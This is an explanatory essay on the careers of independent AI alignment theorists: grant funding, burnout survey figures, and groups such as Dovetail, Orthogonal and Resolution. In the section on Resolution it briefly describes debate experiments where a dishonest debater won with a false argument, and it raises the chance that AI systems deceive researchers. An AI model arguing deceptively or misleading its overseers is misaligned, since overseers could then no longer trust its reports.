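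Demski also set up a page on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly. Demski wrote that it would be much nicer to get money from many people who thought the work was important than to keep justifying it in grant applications. Having many supporters is also safer, since a theorist living on one grant can lose all their income if a single application is refused. Matching the $90,000 that Wentworth expected to earn in 2021 would take 150 supporters paying $50 a month, before fees, and losing one of them would cut the income by less than 1%.

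Finding 150 such people is hard in a field this small. One commenter thought that number was unrealistic, but that a few people might give far more than the page asked for. Somebody soon signed up for a new $500 tier, and another reader proposed one at $10,000 a month. Demski didn't expect Patreon to become the main source of income.

A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter reported that a new group called AFFINE had applied for funding on behalf of several other former MIRI theorists but received relatively little. The theorists would probably have to keep applying separately, the commenter said, and the biggest problem was that they still had no institutional home.

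Demski's "somewhat burned-out feeling" came from the earlier salaried job at MIRI. Demski found it hard to see how highly secret work could do any good. The idea at MIRI had always been that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear, at least to Demski, exactly what. Secrecy also cut off the feedback that public research gets, which Demski thought slowed the work down considerably. So a steady salary and colleagues are not enough to prevent burnout if nobody can say where the research is supposed to lead.

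### How common burnout is

No published survey appears to report the wellbeing of independent alignment theorists separately. The nearest recent one covers people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and other causes they consider especially important. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the psychology website Clearer Thinking, described the results to Luisa Rodriguez of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. They were mostly aged 25 to 45 and had typically worked in their field for under ten years.

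| Experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Fear of not being good enough for the role | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| At least moderate harm to their effectiveness | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

The median respondent reported six problems, but Greenberg found that very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Most were struggling but still able to work.

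Greenberg did not give a response rate. With about 80 answers, the 45% would have a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample, which they were not. People who find their work distressing have more reason to fill in a survey about distress, but Greenberg did not set out to reach people who had already left because of it. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

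Career surveys have similar gaps. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds in early to mid-2024, 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The share of all alumni still doing any of this work could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to about 90%, if none of them had. Many of the independent researchers were probably not theorists, because MATS trains people for several kinds of research.

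Even people who stay in the field may not have stable work. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* tracks 647 alumni of nine fellowships and finds that 72, or 11%, took another fellowship afterwards. They count as retained, although their new income may also end within months. In a MATS follow-up of only 18 people, a third were doing independent research five months after their extra funded period ended, and 17% were unemployed.

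One commenter doubted that working on AI risk is unusually bad for people, and used a chatbot to find figures from universities for comparison. In a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Among 15,626 doctoral students in nine studies, 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety. These surveys asked different questions from Greenberg's, which limits the comparison, but they suggest that insecure research careers harm people's mental health even when they don't believe their work could prevent a catastrophe.

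Another commenter objected that AI safety has more money than academia, so it should not have the same problems. The first commenter replied that a postdoctoral contract usually lasts a year or more, while someone in AI safety may go from a three-month fellowship to a six-month grant and then apply again.

### Why farewell posts mislead

Published accounts such as Möhn's explain people's reasons much better than percentages can, but they come from an unusual group. Writing one takes energy, a willingness to admit failure in public and some hope that people will read it. People who left for a pleasant job in industry have little to explain, and those who are still ashamed may stay silent. The former MIRI contractor who became too embarrassed to talk to people wrote about it only after recovering.

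Suppose 100 researchers leave, 30 of them because of burnout. If half of those 30 write a post about why they left, but only a tenth of the other 70 do, there will be 15 posts about burnout and seven about other reasons. A reader would conclude that burnout causes about two-thirds of departures, when it causes 30%.

Surveys of alumni tend to mislead in the opposite direction from farewell posts. MATS (2026) received 123 responses to a 2025 survey and warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to respond. Combining the two sources doesn't cancel out their errors, because both miss people who left quietly.

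### Money that may stop

Insecure funding is more specific to independent research than the other usual causes of burnout. One MATS alum had tried short grants and found them "too stressful", and had applied for years to any AI safety job that fitted their circumstances. Even researchers whose grants are renewed have to live with the chance that the next renewal will fail.

Independent researchers worry about their career prospects as well as about paying rent. An employed alignment researcher said in a forum discussion that someone who finishes a mediocre doctorate at least has the title, but two years of independent research without a clear result will not look good to employers. Another researcher in the discussion felt they had given up both income and career prospects, and could have gone back to ordinary machine learning if they hadn't felt a duty to help.

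Removing financial worry doesn't always free people to work. One Long-Term Future Fund grantee received the full £40,000 they had requested for six months in a single payment, and lived very cheaply on a canal boat. If they produced nothing before Christmas, the only bad consequence would be losing future grants. They knew what they wanted to write and had explained it to people dozens of times, but for months they couldn't write it, because part of them didn't believe it would bring anyone closer to solving alignment. They organised a retreat instead, which at least produced something they could measure.

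### Nobody to say the work is enough

Independent theorists such as Bussmann have no manager to tell them that a week's work was good enough, so they have to decide for themselves when to stop thinking about it. This problem is worse for independents, but Greenberg's respondents, who were not mainly independent, also had trouble switching off.

Being around other researchers helps only if people can still rest. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a summer at Constellation, a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area where people from many AI safety organisations work. One resident arrived well connected and fairly sure they would make a major life change to join the field. They burned out quickly, returned to a more conventional path and stepped back from the safety work they had been doing before they came. Workload alone did not seem to explain the burnout.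 The resident already found it hard to separate work from the rest of life, and people at Constellation talked about AI over lunch, at home and at parties.

Long hours can be enjoyable in the right setting. The contractor in *Retrospective* easily worked more than ten hours a day on the London engineering course, had a lot of fun, and found the course excellent for both productivity and mental health. The course had a timetable and other participants to talk to. It was also short and gave clear tasks, so it doesn't show that anyone could work like that for years on an open problem.

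### Slow or absent results

Any theorist can go a long time without results. Steven Byrnes studies how to align a future AI that learns somewhat like the brain. *My AGI safety research* compares Byrnes's work in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. The previous year's work, on the neuroscience of human social instincts, had gone quickly, but applying it to alignment was much harder. By December 2025, Byrnes thought that both general plans under consideration had severe, possibly unsolvable problems.

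Byrnes carried on with the same goal in 2026. To stay cheerful, Byrnes had kept a list of things learned since 2024, which grew quite long over the year. Just as important, the Astera Institute and its backer Jed McCaleb had paid for the research since August 2022, so Byrnes could have a discouraging year without having to look for another job. A colleague had also caught a critical mistake in one draft early enough for Byrnes to rethink it.

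Slow results are normal in theoretical work, but they threaten an independent researcher's income. Someone on a six-month grant may have to apply for funding twice in a discouraging year, with little to show each time. Möhn couldn't tell whether his research was useful, yet he had to convince a funder that it was.

### Believing that everything is at stake

The belief that AI could kill everyone affects employees as much as independent researchers. A senior programme manager quoted in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* suspects that burnout can be high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to stop. Greenberg compares constant alarm, which prepares the body for a short burst of action, to training flat out every day, which would injure an Olympic runner.

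The problem is also old. A commenter on *What just happened?* became a research associate at MIRI when it was still called the Singularity Institute, hoping to work on the mathematics of decision theory. They found less mathematics than they had hoped and a great deal of email about saving the world. They tried hard to follow these discussions, found them overwhelming and left later that year. Talk of catastrophe motivates some researchers, but it can drive away people who simply like the mathematics and may be worth keeping.

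*I'm never satisfied*, a former grantmaker's 2026 account, describes a cycle that has repeated for a decade. The writer commits to a grand plan for doing the most good, realises after 6 to 18 months that it will achieve only a small part of what they had hoped, and spends two to four months hating themselves and all their past work until they find a new plan. This happened in several roles, including salaried ones, so working independently cannot be the whole cause.

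High stakes also attract people and give their work meaning, as Greenberg acknowledges, so telling them to care less would weaken their reason for doing it. A theorist can believe the stakes are high and still take weekends off, but this is easier with a secure income and someone who can tell them the week's work was good.

### The case for leaving early

Working alone suits some people, including Bussmann and Altair. One MATS alum called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome" but said the people they had met through the programme helped enormously. Temperament matters, and newcomers may not know whether theirs suits working alone until they try it.

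Bussmann's and Möhn's experiences are an argument for short, deliberate trials. Bussmann learned a lot about working independently in two months, whereas Möhn took four years to reach the point of stopping. A commenter on Wentworth's guide for newcomers worried that people eager to become independent researchers may ignore the financial risk, and suggested deciding beforehand how long to try and what income to reach, and having a tolerable job to return to if it doesn't work. Another commenter had kept an industry job and done alignment as a hobby until new funding was certain, though not every job leaves the time or energy for that.

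*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* warns against judging people too quickly. It is discouraging to hear that you should stay only if your talent is above some threshold, and the post suggests this attitude is a large cause of burnout. After one year, nobody should be confident about how good a researcher will become, because there are almost certainly ways to improve that the researcher hasn't tried.

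Both views can be right, because early verdicts can be correct about most people and still do a lot of damage. Suppose that 20 of 100 newcomers would eventually do valuable work, and that an adviser judges each newcomer correctly 70% of the time. The adviser would tell 62 people to leave and be right about 56 of them, but the other six are 30% of those who would have done valuable work. Setting a limit on the savings or time to spend avoids some of this damage, because researchers can stop when they reach it without concluding that they lack ability.

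Stopping doesn't have to be permanent either. One reader replied to *I'm leaving AI alignment* with a long personal history, starting on a mailing list in 1999, in case circumstances changed and Möhn came back.

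## What changes when theorists join an organisation

Theorists who are tired of living on individual grants have other ways to work on alignment. Some join a loose group that shares one grant, such as Dovetail. Others start a small nonprofit, as the founder of Orthogonal did, or apply for a project grant from a larger body, such as the British government's Alignment Project. Since 2026 a few have taken salaried jobs at Resolution, a large institute. Each arrangement solves some of the problems of working alone but leaves others unsolved and creates new ones.

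| Arrangement | Weaknesses it removes or reduces | Weaknesses it keeps | Weaknesses it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose group | Isolation; errors that nobody catches early | Short funding; few experienced mentors | Leaders who have to follow everyone's project |
| Small nonprofit | Isolation; a separate grant application for each person | Uncertain funding; an agenda that may end if the founder leaves | Administration; dependence on one founder |
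| Project grant | Small budgets; little computing power | A fixed end date; no promise of renewal | The need for a host organisation; milestones; payment after the work |
| Large institute | Isolation; repeated applications; small computing budgets | Dependence on philanthropy | One management; one main funder; competition with smaller groups for experienced people |

### Dovetail, a group built on one grant

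Alex Altair spent 2022 working on optimisation without a partner or mentor. Altair later led a project at AI Safety Camp, then advertised paid fellowships in September 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund provided $60,000. According to Dovetail's report on the fellowship, 14 people applied, and Altair accepted three of them, plus one person from the camp. By mid-February 2025 Altair had paid the four about $24,000 at $25 an hour for roughly 1,000 hours of research, or half a year of full-time work for one person.

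The fellows soon had people to talk to, and arranged to meet and read papers and textbooks together. Altair gained less from the arrangement. Besides Altair, Dovetail's *Contributors* page lists a physicist with a doctorate, a master's student and two undergraduates. Altair had turned down some applicants because they were too advanced to benefit. Altair acknowledged the limits of this experience, saying, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result."

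In the first three months the group wrote four explanations of existing work, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. They spent most of the time learning the field. Altair had let the fellows choose the projects that interested them most, so all four worked on different things and Altair could not keep up. Sharing a grant and a chat server had not been enough to make people follow each other's research. Altair later thought that some of the fellows would have been just as happy working together, and that they should have presented their projects to each other after a few weeks.

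Dovetail did better at this in October 2025, when Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof. By then the group had money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dovetail (2025) advertised ten-week fellowships with two to five meetings a week, paid at a rate of £36,000 a year, and said it would extend some of them to a full year. Altair and Harwood expected newcomers to need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations. That leaves four weeks for research in a ten-week fellowship and 46 in a year-long one, so the longer fellowship costs about five times as much but provides more than 11 times as much research time.

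One of the fellows, Santiago Cifuentes, has extended a theorem showing that if a policy can achieve every goal in a certain set, it must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. His version, which he presented in a series of talks by Dovetail fellows, also covers agents that act partly at random and environments that they can only partly observe.

The group has also recruited beyond the usual forums. In April 2026 the Oxford Mathematical Institute posted a notice for a Dovetail fellowship that required strong mathematics but no experience of AI safety. This search was wider than Refine's, which had drawn applicants who were much alike. But the listing, *Research Fellowship (2026)*, required applicants to be based in the UK, probably because the funding is British.

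### Orthogonal and the case for more organisations

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the field needed many more organisations. Hobbhahn guessed that there were two to 20 times as many capable people as places for them, depending on how much training they would need, but had no solid method for the estimate and admitted to being biased as a founder. Independent research could absorb only a few of these people, because hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk. Most people also enjoy their work more and get more done in a team.

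Hobbhahn thought new organisations would be worth funding even if more than half of them failed, since their staff could take what they had learned to another one. To start them, funders might give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year. A group of five would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million, which is 12 to 36 times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. A funder with little money might have to give up many trials of unknown individuals to support a few such groups.

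Critics told Hobbhahn that the real shortage was of good research agendas and mentors. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead research by leading it, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. Starting this way is easier in experimental research, which has plenty of results to repeat, but Dovetail's fellows have done something similar with published theorems.

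In the same year, Tamsin Leake, who had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations. Its main project was QACI, a plan to write an AI's goal entirely in mathematics by defining what a person would have answered if given a different question to think about. Leake had several researchers ready to work full-time, expected significant progress within "months to years", and hoped to run a fellowship if funding allowed.

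Orthogonal does not appear to have published an account of how these plans turned out. Its donation page repeats them almost word for word. The work may have gone badly, run out of money or continued in private. Leake worried that the organisation's posts could help people build more capable AI, so intended to leave them unlisted by default. This precaution is reasonable if the research is dangerous, but it prevents outsiders from checking the work or learning from a failure. Hobbhahn's argument that little is lost when an organisation fails is weaker when nobody can find out why it failed.

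### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay for research around the world. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of applications. The 60 projects shared £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. That is about 14 times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant, although many recipients are teams.

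Someone with no employer could apply to the Alignment Project, but needed a host organisation. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) first defined an affiliated applicant as someone with an employment contract at the host organisation for the whole grant, which normally prevented even doctoral students from leading a project. After an online information session, AISI published new answers on 13 August, four weeks before the deadline. It said that independent researchers were welcome and that it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money. They could also join somebody else's project as paid consultants. Anyone who had read only the first version could easily have concluded that they were ineligible. AISI has not said how many of the 60 grants went to people without an employer.

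AISI's terms suited institutions better than individuals. It normally paid monthly in arrears, once the researchers had reported on their milestones. A university can pay its staff until the money arrives, but an independent researcher would need savings or a generous host. Milestones are also awkward for a theorist who can't predict when a proof will work. But AISI gave shortlisted applicants an expert to help them improve their proposals, and typically planned monthly calls during the project. For someone who works alone, regular talks with a knowledgeable person may be almost as valuable as the money.

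Some of this money was explicitly for "independent research", a term that usually means something different from what it means in this field. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the Alignment Project and argues that the field needs conceptual work that doesn't fit any one organisation's plans. OpenAI uses "independent" to mean outside the leading AI companies, which includes work by professors with permanent posts, so a large sum for independent research may do little for people who live on grants.

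UK AISI originally promised another round in summer 2026. Its website for *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely and mentions further academic grants instead. Several of Resolution's founders came from the alignment team that ran the first round.

### Resolution's argument for size

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, held the same post at AISI and had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the other founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff within its first couple of months. It aims to have 40 to 80 within two years.

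Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and how much computing it needs. The grant is more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave out in its entire existence. Coefficient Giving made the decision six weeks after the first conversation.

Resolution argues first that alignment researchers with different approaches need to talk often. Its founders believe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within a few years. Over three years, separate organisations that share ideas every six months get six exchanges, while colleagues who talk every week get about 150.

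One of Resolution's own examples is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Game theorists might prove that honest argument is the best strategy once both systems play perfectly. But training might never produce systems that play that way. Someone who understands learning is needed to work out whether it will, and neither specialist's work is much use without the other's.

Experiments can also reveal problems theorists had not thought of. In early tests of debate at OpenAI, which Irving described to 80,000 Hours, Beth Barnes had people argue about physics questions before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a complicated false argument, because the honest debater could tell something was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Irving says this problem is easy to describe mathematically but still has no good solution. A theorist working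 on debate alone might not have learned of it for years.

Resolution's second argument is that a small group can't afford enough engineers to change how companies train their largest models within two or three years. Its founders think no theoretical nonprofit has changed this training yet. Much of the engineering is routine, such as writing instructions for coding agents, testing software and having one company's model check another's. A large institute can build the tools for this once for all its teams.

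The founders also expect AI to speed up theory more easily than some kinds of experiment, because a computer can check a model's formal proof, while people may still have to work out whether a promising experimental result means what they hope. Resolution wants to use proofs and experiments together, so that a mistaken idea has to pass two different tests. But its founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems do not try to deceive them, because noticing some mistakes takes good research judgement.

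The remaining argument is that a large institute can spread the cost of security and fundraising over many projects. Resolution expects AI companies to restrict access to some of their best models and to want good security before sharing them with outsiders. It also expects to raise money more easily as one organisation than its teams would separately.

These are better reasons for theorists to work together on proofs, experiments and tools than on the search for basic concepts. An institute can give ten conjectures to ten people or AI systems, but it can't divide the work of inventing a definition that way.

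### A federation of research teams

People who talk every week may also come to think alike. Resolution's founders believe this has happened at the AI companies, where safety researchers have settled on a few mostly experimental strategies. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving attributes this to the companies' particular strengths, their culture and some groupthink. He once assumed that most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside an AI company, and now calls that "a bad take".

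Resolution has a federated structure to keep its approaches distinct. A handful of research directors report to Irving, and each runs an area with substantial freedom to choose its direction, culture and staff. The first areas include learning theory, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Researchers with a different approach can propose a new area.

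The simulations of scientific communities described earlier somewhat support this design, because a director with a secure budget could keep exploring an unpopular option while still hearing everyone else's results. The design will run into difficulty if Irving or the funder loses confidence in an area, as MIRI's leaders did in agent foundations.

### The agent foundations team

The new agent foundations team has five members, which is large for its field. Hobbhahn had cited work by Kaarel Hänni and by Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus as examples that deserved $500,000 or more in funding for a year. Three years later, both researchers were working for Resolution.

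Gillen says the team will continue in the spirit of the one at MIRI. The team is currently working on how minds form concepts, when one agent can justifiably trust another, and how to give game theory better foundations. The members also plan to spend plenty of time exploring. Gillen thinks curiosity is useful as well as enjoyable, because people who think only about reducing risk tend to drift away from the deepest confusions.

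They joined partly to find out whether AI could speed up their research, and partly to have knowledgeable colleagues who also love theory. Gillen is unsure how much AI will help, but thinks it is worth trying. A salary presumably also mattered to Demski, who had been looking for funding in 2024, though Gillen's announcement doesn't mention money.

Gillen had worried that Resolution might make AI more capable in general by automating alignment research, leaving less time to solve alignment. An AI that can run alignment experiments can probably run other experiments too. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will make good use of existing models and avoid research that would improve their general abilities. But the team does not want its decision to join taken as a moral or technical endorsement of everything else at Resolution, and it expects to disagree with some of the other teams' priorities.

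Irving and Gillen also differ over timing. Irving's most likely estimate is that superintelligence will arrive in two to three years. Gillen doubts that agent foundations, or most other safety work, will be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and considers slowing the race a higher priority than technical research. Irving also wants AI companies to slow down now, but the two may still disagree about how to spend the institute's money if nobody does. Resolution hopes to apply some ideas from agent foundations to today's language models, which could help the team show that its work is useful but could also draw it away from the slow work it wants to do.

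### Computing budgets and restricted models

Until recently a theorist needed little equipment, so a grantee working alone had the necessary tools but no colleagues. AI has begun to change this. A theorist who spent $2,000 a month on AI models to search for proofs would use $12,000 in six months, or 30% of a $40,000 grant. Resolution initially aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million, and was prepared to seek at least ten times more if automation went well, because it expects most of its impact to depend on using AI heavily.

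More money would not be enough to get an independent researcher access to restricted models. An AI company may refuse to share its best model with people who can't protect it, and may not be free to decide alone who gets access. An institute can pay for security staff and controlled computers, which a person working at home can't realistically do. Resolution can at least negotiate for access, though its size does not guarantee that it will succeed.

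So far, theorists have managed well with publicly available models, as Lorell did with the natural latents proof. AI has also made some work affordable for small groups. During its first fellowship, Dovetail tried to hire people to write two known theorems in Lean, but this would probably have cost far more than the result was worth. AI models can now do most of that work.

The disadvantage is also smaller for people looking for concepts. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that models do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. Irving thinks that work needing full-scale training or complete access to a leading model's internals is easiest to do at AI companies. Agent foundations research rarely needs either. A theorist with an original definition and an ordinary AI subscription could still do important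 work, but others might prove the definition's consequences first.

Independent researchers can get some help from larger bodies. The Alignment Project offered computing power and credits for using AI models. Resolution would like to share its tools with smaller organisations, though it does not know how far the security rules for restricted models will allow this. It also has a small budget for grants to outside researchers.

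### One management and one main funder

Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder. It was also a major donor to the Long-Term Future Fund, so a theorist who moves from small grants to a salary may still depend on the same funder. Resolution plans to seek other funders once it has results.

When teams share a funder, the chance that they all lose their funding at once rises sharply, while the chance that at least one succeeds falls only slightly. Suppose that six teams each have a 10% chance of an important result if their funding lasts, and a 30% chance of losing it too soon. If each team has its own funder, and the funders decide independently, the chance of at least one result is 35%. If all six depend on the same funder, it is 33%. Working together would make up the difference if it raised each team's chance from 10% to 11%. But the chance of all six losing their funding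 rises from less than 0.1% to 30%, and a small field would then lose much of its expertise through one funder's decision.

Management also decides who can join. One researcher signed an offer to work on agent foundations at Resolution, but the founders then withdrew it. According to the researcher, the founders feared that controversial public statements the researcher had made about politics would make it harder to hire other people. The researcher had wanted to join because Resolution took deep theories of intelligence seriously, but now expected it to be a worse place for open-ended thinking. A reader of this account replied that the founders might have been right about the effect on recruitment, and that their decision was not necessarily unprincipled. The researcher and the reader could both be right. An independent theorist with unpopular opinions may struggle to find a funder, but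 does not have to be acceptable to 80 colleagues.

Employees also need approval to publish. Resolution intends to publish quickly and openly by default, after checking whether the work could help someone do harm. This is more open than Orthogonal's policy or the secrecy that Demski disliked at MIRI, but it still gives the institute a say over publication that an independent theorist posting on a forum does not have to consider.

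### Fewer openings for newcomers

Resolution's founders admit that they may make it harder for people to enter the field. They plan to hire experienced researchers across a range of seniority, but not people who still need substantial mentoring. Experienced researchers are already scarce, and any who join Resolution are unavailable to lead new groups. Newcomers could therefore lose possible mentors to Resolution while being too inexperienced to work there themselves.

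The founders call this effect unwelcome and have asked for ideas. They want the field to create posts for younger researchers with their own agendas, similar to postdoctoral positions. They also intend to encourage donors to support smaller organisations, and may eventually pass on more money themselves. These plans are sensible, but Resolution will compete with the same organisations for staff, and it pays much more than nonprofits and universities usually do.

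Gillen's team wants to hire interns and junior researchers after recruiting more experienced people. Altair found that newcomers to Dovetail needed about three months before they could do much research, even with regular help. A team under pressure to produce results within two or three years will have good reasons to keep putting off hiring junior people.
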